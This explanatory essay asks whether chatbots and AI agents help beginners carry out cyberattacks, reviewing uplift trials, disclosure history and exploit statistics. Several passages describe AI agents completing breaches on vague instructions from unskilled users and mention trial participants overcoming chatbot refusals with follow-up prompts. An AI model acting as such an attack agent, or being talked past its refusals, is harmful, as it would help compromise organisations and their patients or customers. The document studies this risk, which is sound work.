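# Do chatbots that explain security make cyberattacks easier for beginners?

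## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language and can also write computer code. It can explain how a famous break-in worked, what a piece of attack software does, or why a certain programming mistake is dangerous. Students and system administrators ask such questions every day, but people who mean harm can ask them too. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on digital security, wrote in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI "lowers the barrier" for novice criminals. This was a forecast based on analysts' judgement. Several researchers have tested whether it holds for people with no security training, who could already read any amount of public material.

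The answer depends largely on whether the model explains or acts. Trials with 2024 and 2025 chatbots found small or uncertain gains for beginners. For example, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found mostly statistically insignificant gains among 157 participants. Some of the same researchers then gave the same challenges to an AI agent, a model connected to tools so that it can carry out steps itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly everyone with a chatbot had failed to solve.

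Dates therefore matter a lot in this subject. In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* rated fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks as unlikely up to 2027. By December 2026 the agency was telling all organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that their risks had changed.

### A flaw in a dentist's booking program

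One example of a vulnerability is a mistake in a dental practice's online booking program that, under certain odd conditions, shows one patient's record to another. NIST's *vulnerability* page, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions, and several of them cover weak procedures as well as weak software. A receptionist's habit of resetting a password for anyone who phones would also count.

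An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is the corrected version that the software company sends out, and it protects only those practices that install it. A flaw that has no fix yet is called a zero-day. Once a fix exists, the flaw is a "known" vulnerability, and attackers look for systems that nobody has updated. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC said the gap between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation is usually a matter of days. Known flaws suit beginners because someone else has already found them.

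Holding the dental practice to ransom takes much more than seeing one stranger's record. An attacker has to learn that the practice runs the faulty version, get in, reach the computer that holds the patient files, copy or lock them, and collect the money. Security people call such a sequence an attack chain. There is no agreed way to divide it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses seven steps, while MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has fourteen categories.

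A chatbot's help is hard to measure because an attack has several stages, and all of them must succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner succeeds 90% of the time at each of six stages and 5% of the time at the seventh. If the stages are independent, the whole attack works about 2.7% of the time. Making the six easy stages certain raises that to 5%, while raising only the seventh stage to 90% brings it to 48%. A chatbot that explains most of an attack well might therefore help less than one that clears up a single obscure point.

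In 2024, the NCSC forecast that gains for the least skilled attackers would vary by task. It predicted a significant gain, from a low base, in tricking people and stealing passwords. It predicted a moderate gain in making attack tools and no gain in moving from one compromised machine to the next.

### Who counts as a beginner, and compared with what

A novice is a person without training or practice in attacking computer systems, but researchers and agencies draw the line in different places. The RAND trial separated novices from "technical participants", some of whom had a security background. The NCSC's lowest tier holds opportunistic criminals, hacktivists and less-skilled hackers-for-hire, all of whom are already involved in cyberattacks. A finding about one of these groups may not apply to a curious student, and vice versa.

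"Script kiddie" is a derogatory security term for an attacker who runs other people's tools without understanding them. The term dates from the late 1980s, so unskilled attackers long predate chatbots. Script kiddies were limited by the supply of these tools. Sperisen and colleagues point out that even to exploit a known flaw, they needed a more skilled programmer to have prepared the code, whereas an agent can now write such code on demand.

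Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026) calls the word a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. For that paper, Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers with experience of measuring uplift. The measured uplift depends on what the comparison group may use instead of the model. Studies usually choose an internet-only baseline, in which that group may use search engines and public pages but no AI model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) built that comparison into their definition of uplift when they studied novices in biology, and security researchers have done the same.

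Limiting the control group to an internet without AI is reasonable, but it is getting harder to maintain. Companies keep building AI into everyday tools, so fewer and fewer people use the internet without it. Participants can also cheat by opening a chatbot in another browser tab. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably could not get the drug.

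Marginal risk is the risk of harm in the world that a model adds beyond what existing tools and public material already allow. It differs from uplift, which concerns a person's performance on a task. A model could help a beginner enormously with an attack on the booking program and add almost no risk, because every practice patched the program last year. A model that helped each person only slightly could add a good deal of risk if it helped a hundred thousand people. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of marginal risk to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and names web search as one of the older technologies to compare them with.

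Most security knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. The company that sold the booking program needs the same account of the flaw that an attacker would want. Tools can be dual-use too. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described real incidents in which attackers used AI software made for red teaming, the practice of attacking an organisation with its permission to find its weak points.

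### Explanation, code and action

Suppose someone with no training wants to break into a dentist's website. A chatbot might explain clearly why the booking program leaks records. The person would still have to find out whether this dentist uses the faulty version, turn the explanation into working code, and work out what went wrong if nothing happens. If the chatbot also writes the code, the person still has to run it in the right place and notice when it has failed. An agent takes a goal, tries something, reads the result and tries again. In the RAND retest, the people running the agent used plain prompts with no real security knowledge in them, and stepped in mainly when a process hung.

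Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. When people with a chatbot fail a challenge, the model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had the knowledge but the people could not apply it. The trial result looks the same in both cases, but an agent changes the outcome only in the second, because it doesn't need a person to apply the knowledge. Poor results in a chatbot trial therefore don't show the limit of what agents can do.

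*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) defines "help" as what an AI system accomplishes by itself and expressly excludes improvement in human performance, so its results also cannot show that reading a chatbot's explanations makes a beginner more capable. Model-written code falls somewhere between explanation and autonomous action. Che, Poveda and colleagues tested it separately in *Script Kiddie Uplift* and found that novices who had it got nearly one step further on average than novices with only the internet. It is unclear how much of that gain an explanation alone would have produced.

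An agent's results still depend on its user. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). People made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. Those sessions were coding work in general, so the comparison with attackers is loose, but the findings suggest that a beginner with an agent is still some way behind an expert with the same agent.

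The three kinds of help also overlap. Having to install an agent can deter a non-technical person, and Sperisen and colleagues observe that chatbots can help with the installation. The explanation that matters most might therefore contain nothing about hacking.

### Four things a lower barrier can mean

People who say that AI lowers the barrier to cyberattacks may mean that more people try, that more of those who try succeed, that they succeed faster, or that they do more damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give a way to keep most of this apart. They break risk into four factors, which in simplified form multiply together:

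expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In another invented example, a thousand attackers each try twice a year, succeed once in every hundred attempts and cause £10,000 of damage per success, which comes to £200,000 of harm a year. Doubling any one of these four figures doubles the harm. No single change looks dramatic, but doubling all four raises the harm sixteenfold, to £3.2 million.

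The formula accounts for speed mostly through the number of attempts, since an attacker who finishes in a day what used to take a week can try more often. Speed also affects the chance of success, because a faster attacker is more likely to strike before the vulnerability is patched. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) emphasises speed, concluding that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors and unlikely to change their goals.

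Damage depends largely on whom the attacker can reach. Murray and colleagues use "target uplift" to mean the ability to attack larger and better defended victims, and distinguish it from a higher chance of success per attack and from the ability to launch more attacks. A beginner who can now break into one dental practice has gained a different ability from a gang that can now break into a hospital group.

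The team estimated its factors by asking security experts, and language models playing experts, to translate AI test scores into real-world effects. Some scores came from *Cybench* (2024), a collection of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are legal hacking exercises solved by finding a hidden piece of text. The estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it in seven of nine attack scenarios. No single factor accounted for the increase across the scenarios. The least skilled attackers also didn't consistently gain more than the most skilled, which is some evidence against the common view that AI mainly helps beginners. But these are estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

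### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised trial is the best way to test whether a model causes a difference. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the model. But these trials are artificial. The participants are volunteers who have different motives from criminals and nothing to fear, and they work on practice systems. One researcher running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that if the tasks are unrealistic, there is no reason to care about the uplift. Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule it out on untested routes.

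Small samples are also a problem. The 16 studies that the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants. With samples that small, a moderate real gain can easily fail to reach statistical significance, meaning that chance alone could plausibly have produced the gap. A non-significant result in a chatbot trial therefore doesn't show that the chatbot had no effect. Trials reveal little about the first of the four meanings, because the researchers recruited the participants and asked them to try.

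Case reports are more realistic than trials. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who often gave an agent only vague instructions and let it fill in the gaps. Researchers at OALABS, a security research group, pieced this together from more than a thousand agent sessions on a compromised server. So this has happened at least once, but we don't know how often, because attackers whose logs nobody recovers aren't counted. There is also no control group, so we can only guess what this person would have managed with a search engine and somebody else's tools.

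Attack counts cover far more cases but are weaker evidence about causes. Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, but said that the attacks exploited old weaknesses and that the tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. Such a rise could come from beginners joining in or from professionals working faster, and the total would look the same in either case.

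## What public security material already offered beginners

A comparison group that uses only the internet still has an enormous amount of security material, most of it free. This abundance is fairly recent. Around 1989, the American programmer Dan Farmer wanted to write a program to test computers for security weaknesses. In Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014), Farmer recalled searching for months and finding one book, a small pile of articles and a master's thesis.

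A beginner today could start with Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each disclosed flaw a number. By July 2024 it held about 235,000 entries. An entry usually names the product, the affected versions and the type of flaw, which is rarely enough for an attack. A proof of concept is more useful to an attacker because it demonstrates the flaw, often with a short program. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected 470,921 reports of proofs of concept from 13 public platforms. The two largest sources were bug trackers, where software developers discuss errors publicly. Several dedicated exploit collections held tens of thousands of reports each. The team could match a proof of concept to only 21% of the flaws on the CVE list, but the true share is probably higher because more than four-fifths of the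 reports carried no CVE number.

With free tools, beginners don't have to understand the demonstrations. The Metasploit toolkit, for example, packages exploits for reuse. The security firm Securosis observed in *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure* that such tools had sharply cut the skill needed to turn a published flaw into an attack, and that exploits now appeared within hours or days instead of months. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes how exploits for websites usually reach beginners. A skilled hacker finds one and keeps it private while there are plenty of vulnerable sites. When these run short, the hacker sells the exploit or publishes it to gain a reputation. It then ends up in popular kits, and script kiddies use it against the remaining vulnerable sites, often causing a second wave of break-ins.

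Beginners can also find plenty of teaching in university and company courses, videos, and forums where strangers answer questions. Practice sites let users legally break into deliberately weak machines, and many professionals train this way.

### SATAN and the fear of arming beginners

Long before chatbots existed, security specialists argued about whether such material helps beginners attack. In 1993 Farmer and the Dutch programmer Wietse Venema wrote a paper on how intruders break into computers, so that administrators could try the same methods on their own systems. They then wrote the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN, a program that automated the checks. It examined computers over a network and listed likely weaknesses but did not break in.

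The plan to give SATAN away caused alarm. In *Call Me Irresponsible*, an editorial in a programmers' magazine, Erickson (1995) quoted the head of the US Defense Department's computer-security team, who compared the release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old". A security consultant compared it to handing out rocket launchers. Farmer accepted that some people would do serious damage with the program, but expected it to make administrators more careful. Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, proposed three alternatives, which were to release SATAN only to the company's own customers, turn it into a product or drop it. By Farmer's account, Farmer refused and left, but Erickson reported that the company fired Farmer.

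Some of SATAN's supporters replied that it added nothing new. In April 1995 someone on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, wrote that malicious hackers had their own tools anyway, and that programs that could be abused in the same way had long been online. People now say much the same about chatbots. The argument holds better for skilled intruders than for beginners, because Farmer and Venema set out to make SATAN unusually easy to use. Farmer says in *Dan Farmer* (Grimes, 2005) that they wanted a friendly, accessible scanner because people knew so little about security.

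The two also tried to give defenders a head start. They planned to send the program to selected expert sites on 24 February 1995, to selected major sites on 15 March and to everyone on 5 April, according to the schedule preserved in Sun Managers' *Summary*, a mailing-list post. The plan partly failed because Kevin Mitnick, a notorious hacker, broke into Farmer's system and took an early copy.

Farmer later said that the internet had survived, and that the uproar had made organisations realise they needed such a product. By 2001 companies were selling similar scanners as ordinary administration software. So the worst predictions were wrong, but neither of Farmer's accounts includes a count of break-ins before and after the release. A few hundred beginners could have used SATAN to find victims, as Farmer had half expected, without threatening the internet's survival.

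### The quarrel over full disclosure

The dispute resumed in 2001 after a series of worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed researchers who published step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Each of the worms used a flaw for which such instructions were already widely available, and some reused the published code and file names. As a result, Culp wrote, "relative novices" could build highly destructive software. He also argued that administrators didn't need the details, because they could install the patch without knowing how the attack worked, much as people take aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

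In the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2001) defended full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw's details for everyone. Before this became the norm, Schneier argued, researchers reported flaws privately, and software companies left many of them unfixed for years. Some companies threatened the people who had found them. Schneier thought demonstration code was necessary because a company could dismiss a vaguely described flaw as theoretical. The case for secrecy also depended on the researcher having found the flaw first, but attackers had sometimes known about it for months.

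Culp and Schneier can both be right, because they were partly talking about different people. Culp's strongest evidence was that few users had installed the patches for the flaws, although these had existed for up to a year before the worms spread. Publicity had clearly failed to frighten users into action. Schneier's strongest evidence was that software companies had started writing patches faster. A beginner with a copied exploit benefits from the delay between a patch coming out and people installing it, which full disclosure did little to shorten.

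Schneier, who noted that a finished tool gives people the ability to attack without the skill, called it irresponsible and possibly criminal to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He accepted research papers and demonstration code but objected to point-and-click tools for script kiddies. This distinction made sense when it took a capable programmer to turn a paper or demonstration into such a tool. It is much harder to maintain if a model can do that work, since publishing the description may then come close to publishing the tool.

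The industry settled on a compromise called responsible or coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software company privately, gives it time to prepare a patch, and then publishes. Schneier approved, but argued in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that companies cooperate only because researchers could otherwise publish everything.

### What happened to attacks after publication

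Several teams have since measured what Culp and Schneier were arguing about. The most dramatic figure comes from flaws that attackers were already using in secret. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) recounts that Bilge and Dumitras found 18 such flaws in data from 11 million computers, and that the secret attacks had lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. We would expect such a rise if knowledge of the flaws spread from a few people to everyone. But that figure is the upper end for a small and unusual group of flaws.

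Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws that finders had announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with attacks on flaws they had first reported privately. The data were 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, which a Temple University summary dates to 2006 and 2007. Full disclosure brought the first attacks sooner and spread attacks to more of the firms. The effect was larger when many flaws came out together, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. Yet the total number of attacks was about the same for both groups, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner.

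In an article for the LSE Business Review, the two researchers interpreted the early ending as a sign that defenders had also acted faster, since attackers drop an exploit once it stops working. The researchers therefore declined to conclude that private reporting is better, and presented their results as a measure of the trade-off. An alert also indicates only an attempted attack. Early attempts seem likely to succeed more often than late ones, because fewer victims have patched, so the same number of attempts could do more harm if they came earlier.

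Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to study exploit code. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) followed 473 flaws that attackers had used. Attackers were ahead of defenders for about 9 of the 15 months studied, and for 12 of the 15 when exploit code came out before the patch. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covered almost 60,000 flaws and patching records from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average. The figure in Volume 6 was 47 days, and part of the increase came from following the flaws for longer.

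Cyentia also tested whether early exploit code helped defenders enough to make up for this, and found no sign that it did. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit code preceded the patch, compared with 53 days for other flaws, and the signatures that let security products recognise an attack also came out later. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, at six times as many organisations, as those without.

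The public code probably doesn't account for all of the 15-fold difference. A serious flaw in popular software attracts both exploit writers and attackers, so public code and attacks would occur together even if neither caused the other. Cyentia found an even larger gap, nearly 30-fold, among flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine. This answers the objection that some flaws need no code to exploit, but popularity could still explain part of the gap. Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about totals doesn't contradict Cyentia's, because they compared two ways of announcing flaws, while Cyentia compared flaws with and without public code.

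Cyentia's totals also give reason to doubt that published code leads straight to attacks. Of the flaws it studied, 6.5% had public exploit code and 3.7% had recorded attacks, but only 1.3% had both. So about four in five flaws with public code had no recorded attacks, and about two-thirds of the attacked flaws had no known public code.

Code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw often appears soon after the flaw is disclosed. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined serious flaws that attackers were known to have used and that had a public demonstration, and found a median delay of 12 days between disclosure and demonstration. It looked more closely at 37 flaws that had a public detection rule. For 33 of them, a demonstration in Python was available a median of 22 days before the first rule. A beginner could therefore often find a working example weeks before a defender could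 find a ready-made way to detect its use.

More disclosure doesn't always bring more exploitation. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology firms without access, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. Attackers already had capable chatbots to help them read the new entries, so this is some evidence that not every extra description leads to an attack. However, Mosk counted exploited flaws rather than victims, and the number of victims can vary widely from one flaw to another.

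These studies link published code to faster and wider attacks. None of them identified the attackers, so they don't show how much of this comes from beginners.

### Which attackers gain from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to think about whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more. They were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 using the vocabulary of responsible disclosure. They asked whether the lessons of computer security apply to AI research, and to answer this they worked out why disclosure often favours defenders in security.

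For attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first consider "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other. They then consider whether attackers can absorb and apply it. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The zone's boundaries depend on what someone publishes. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, while ready-made code extends the zone to people with much less ability, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "script kiddie" case.

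Defenders also benefit only from information that is new to them and that they can use. For it to help, a solution must exist, people must work on finding it, and it must be easy to distribute. Software meets these conditions well, because a company can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only real remedy was to replace the locks. At the dental practice, an article about the flawed booking program would probably help defenders, because the software company can fix every copy. An article about receptionists who reset passwords over the phone would help them less, because people's habits are hard to change and can't be fixed with an update.

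Although this framework predates ChatGPT, it helps identify what a chatbot changes. A chatbot that explains a known flaw adds nothing to public knowledge, but it may help someone who could not have understood or applied the original material. The Goldilocks zone would then extend to less skilled people. The explanation may also help defenders, and a dental practice whose only administrator comes in on Thursdays may need it as much as any attacker. Which side gains more depends largely on how quickly the defender can act on the explanation.

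Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. A chatbot company makes a similar excuse when it answers a question because its competitors would. Pages that are already public are different, because no company's decision can remove them.

### What a chatbot adds to public pages

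The argument that the knowledge was already public is fairly strong. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023) points out that script kiddies already combine online information with known flaws. They were motivated enough to study videos, forums and coding tutorials. Attackers also seemed to have enough material. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that they used only a small fraction of known flaws and relied on the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale. Exploit kits, the packages that criminals sold on black markets, had come to contain three or four exploits each. If these were enough for millions of attacks, better explanations of the other hundred thousand flaws might change little.

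The counterargument is that beginners need more than access to published material. A chatbot can pick the relevant page from thousands, put it into simpler words or another language, adapt it to the user's case and suggest why an attempt failed. Forums offered some of this help, but slowly, and only if a knowledgeable stranger chose to answer. Kucharavy and colleagues noted in 2023 that ChatGPT could already handle Swiss German dialects, so weak English is much less of an obstacle than it was.

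Dang and colleagues have the most direct evidence that public material needs this kind of work. The reports they collected typically lacked about 30% of the information needed to reproduce the flaw, especially how to set up the software and trigger the fault. Eight security experts tried to reproduce 150 flaws from the public reports alone and succeeded with 42 (28%). When the researchers combined information from several sources and used a language model to fill in missing details and diagnose errors, the success rate rose to 78.7%.

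This is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much came from the model, since combining several sources would have helped by itself. The participants were also experts. Beginners might gain more because they have more gaps to fill, or less because they can't tell when the model fills one wrongly. Many of the failures came from trouble setting up the vulnerable software on a test machine. An attacker doesn't need to do this because the victim has already installed the software, but then can't look inside the victim's machine to see what went wrong.

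Chatbots' unreliability was a bigger objection in 2023 than it is now. Kucharavy and colleagues cited factual error rates of 20–30% for GPT-4, depending on the subject. A beginner who relied on it could waste days on a mistake that an expert would notice at once. Models have improved a lot since, and a chatbot that can read an error message can also correct some of its own bad advice.

I find the reply more persuasive about effort than about results. Beginners couldn't necessarily use material just because it was public, as the experts' 28% shows. But saving effort matters only if effort was what stopped people, and it's unclear from the chatbot trials whether it was.

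Kucharavy and colleagues also raised the possibility that easy help could hold beginners back, because someone who lets a model piece together a first malicious program may never learn the more advanced techniques. Research on learning in general had suggested this effect. They thought it more likely that people already willing to study malware would use the model as a tutor. No data from attackers supported either view. If easy help does hold beginners back, chatbots could produce more low-skilled attackers and fewer who become really dangerous.

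### Too many targets, too few attackers

Most of this argument assumes that attackers lacked knowledge. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, argues instead that attackers themselves were scarce. Sanabria's main example is the 2016 break-in at Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords against private code repositories, and it found more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the organisations these passwords gave access to by popularity and started with Uber. By the time the police caught them, they had used only one other set of credentials, leaving more than 99.99% unused. On this view, an ordinary company was fairly safe because nobody had got round to attacking it.

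If Sanabria is right, the "already public" argument is true but somewhat irrelevant, because saving beginners hours of work matters more than giving them better explanations. A chatbot saves some of those hours, and an agent can take over most of the work. In the earlier formula, the main change would be in the number of attackers and attempts, even if the chance of success stayed low.

Sanabria supports this with research by NorForge, a consultancy, on criminals who used an open-source agent called Cairn. They gave it goals of only a few words. It failed about 90% of the time, and each target cost them $4.17, or roughly $50 per successful break-in. At that price the failures hardly matter, though a human attacker who failed as often might give up. The victims had mostly made basic mistakes, so the criminals had little need for advanced knowledge. NorForge could watch these criminals only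 because they had left their own control panels unprotected.

The Uber case fits the older view in one respect. The attackers had plenty of targets, but they still had to pay a programmer to write the script that found them, and chatbots write short scripts well.

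## Trials in which people attempted attacks with and without a chatbot

Several teams have asked people to break into practice systems with and without a chatbot. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a study by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports an early experiment in which only four people spent a week in June 2023 playing online hacking games with help from either ChatGPT or Google Search. Three had never written code, and the fourth had three years of coding experience. Everyone played two series of games, one set on a remote computer and the other on a website, and each series got harder level by level.

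ChatGPT seemed to help the beginners produce working code and commands faster. It also gave them false answers, which they were ill-equipped to recognise. Its safeguards made it less useful to people who wanted general guidance on what to do next, but did not stop them altogether. With only four people, the trial was far too small to measure an effect.

### Meta's test on its own staff

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trial that Meta ran in 2024 with 62 employee volunteers and Llama 3 405B, its largest model at the time. Half the volunteers were experts in offensive security, meaning they attacked systems for a living with permission, and half were technical staff with no security expertise. The non-experts were novices only at security, because technical employees of a large software company know a lot that people in non-technical jobs don't.

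Participants first spent an hour on a challenge from Hack The Box, a service that hosts practice systems. They could use search engines but not a language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, and the researchers encouraged them to use Llama 3 as a chatbot. The researchers split each challenge into four phases, from looking over the network to gaining fuller control of a machine, and recorded how many phases people completed and how long each one took.

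The non-experts completed 22% more phases with the model and spent about nine minutes less on each, but none of them finished either challenge. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model and saved less than two minutes on each. Neither group's change in completed phases was statistically significant, because people's results varied so much. The 22% is a relative increase, so a hypothetical non-expert who completed two of the four phases without the model would complete about two and a half with it.

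Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". Novices got through some phases faster, but those phases wouldn't have taken them much longer without the model. The novices were more positive, and some reported that they used less mental effort and felt they learned faster. The experts were divided. One said that "the AI is as bad as I am", and another found it good at weighing up possible next steps but poor at picking a specific exploit.

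The main problem with this design is that volunteers always used the model in the second session. Those who did better in that session may have improved because of the first hour's practice, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also list two problems that would have had the opposite effect. Some second sessions ran into scheduled meetings, which put people under time pressure. Some volunteers also hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output. One answer quoted in the paper took 37 seconds to generate. Thirty answers like that would take up more than 18 minutes of the hour, although people can start reading before an answer is complete.

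The 22% could therefore be too high or too low. Researchers usually deal with this by counterbalancing, giving half of the volunteers the model in the first hour and the other half in the second, so that practice benefits both conditions equally. Researchers would also swap the two challenges around, in case one was harder than the other.

The experts' results provide a rough check on the order effect. They completed the same two hours in the same order and did slightly worse in the second, so practice can't have improved everyone's performance. But an expert has much less to learn from an hour on a practice system than a novice does, so the novices might still have improved without the model.

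The design has the advantage of comparing each person's performance with and without a chatbot. In a study with about 31 non-experts, a few talented people in one group could easily hide any effect of the chatbot, and testing everyone both ways removes most of that problem. Differences between the two challenges could still affect the results, and an hour is a short time to complete four phases.

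Meta was also testing a model that it was about to give away, so a finding of little risk suited the company. But Wan and colleagues disclosed the study's weaknesses and warned that it could detect only large effects. The study is fairly good evidence that a 2024 chatbot didn't turn technical staff into competent attackers within an hour, but much weaker evidence about smaller gains or about people with more time.

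### RAND's trial for the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a larger trial from RAND, which avoided the order problem by having each participant work under only one condition. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues randomly assigned 157 people, about half to groups with AI access and the rest to control groups without it. The chatbots included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some were months older than others, so the results average over models of rather different ability.

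The participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to the attacker's goal. The material covered networks, operating systems, and how to find and exploit flaws. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants had eight hours, which is much closer to how a determined beginner might work than the one hour Meta allowed.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. The practical effect of such a difference depends on the completion rate without AI. An 18-point rise would nearly triple the number of people who succeed if the rate started at 10%, but would add only about a third if it started at 50%. Most of the estimates across the chains and skill groups were not statistically significant.

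Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. This floor effect limits how much we can learn from the completion rates. A chatbot might have taken people from a tenth of the way through a chain to three-quarters, and both groups would still have scored close to zero. With the chatbots of 2025 and a full working day, people nearly always failed to complete an attack of that difficulty, though an agent with newer models later completed one.

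In their summary, Aguirre and colleagues say that the control groups had no AI access, but not whether they could search the web. If they could, the 18-point gain is the chatbot's advantage over public material; if not, a search engine might have provided some of the same gain. The general finding of little uplift holds either way, because a control group with nothing to read would only have made the chatbots look better.

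Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. The novices' gain was not statistically significant either, and the comparison covers only people who finished. The real speedup could be larger than 2.2 times if the chatbot helped slow people finish, because their long times would raise the AI group's average, while slow people without a chatbot would not finish and so would not be counted. It could just as well be smaller, because when few people finish, one or two unusually quick ones can shift the average a lot.

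Refusals probably reduced the gains somewhat. A model refused a query from half of the people with AI access, and 40% of those people (roughly 16) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured chatbots with their safeguards in place, as ordinary customers use them, and someone with a model that never refused might have gained more. But refusals can't explain most of the failures, because nearly all of the people who met no refusals failed the harder chains too.

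### Getting started and carrying on

Aguirre and colleagues also found that AI helped novices most on the first questions in a chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, in contrast to "execution" uplift, which would make a person better at every task in the chain. They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue.

With the dentist's booking program, onboarding help would let a beginner learn what sort of software it is, get the necessary tools running and see a first encouraging result. Execution help would be useful hours later, when a promising approach fails for a reason that no tutorial mentions. A chatbot could plausibly be better at onboarding, because early questions tend to be general and thousands of public pages answer them, whereas later ones depend on details of one system that the chatbot can't see. The Meta expert who found Llama 3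 better at next steps than at specific exploits described much the same difference.

If a chatbot helps mainly with things that are easy to look up, it may only speed up progress that beginners would have made anyway. The novices in Meta's trial fit this reading, because they saved time mostly on phases that were already quick. But the first step may be the hardest for a complete beginner. Someone who can't get the tools to run never reaches the stage where talent or patience would matter, and can still be stuck after eight hours.

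An early gain also makes later gains hard to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 100 novices, 30 of whom can answer the first question without help. With a chatbot, another 30 answer it. The chatbot doesn't help with the second question, which the 30 abler novices answer 80% of the time and the others 40%. The success rate on the second question is then 80% without the chatbot (24 of the 30 people who reach it) and 60% with it (36 of 60).

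The chatbot got 36 people through the second question instead of 24, but a researcher who looked only at people who reached that question would conclude that it had made them worse. Counting successes among all 100 people in each group avoids this mistake, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable but not the people left in each group later. Some of Meta's results could have the same problem, since its timing curves included only the phases that a person had started. Weak uplift on later questions could therefore partly reflect weaker people who got that far because of the chatbot.

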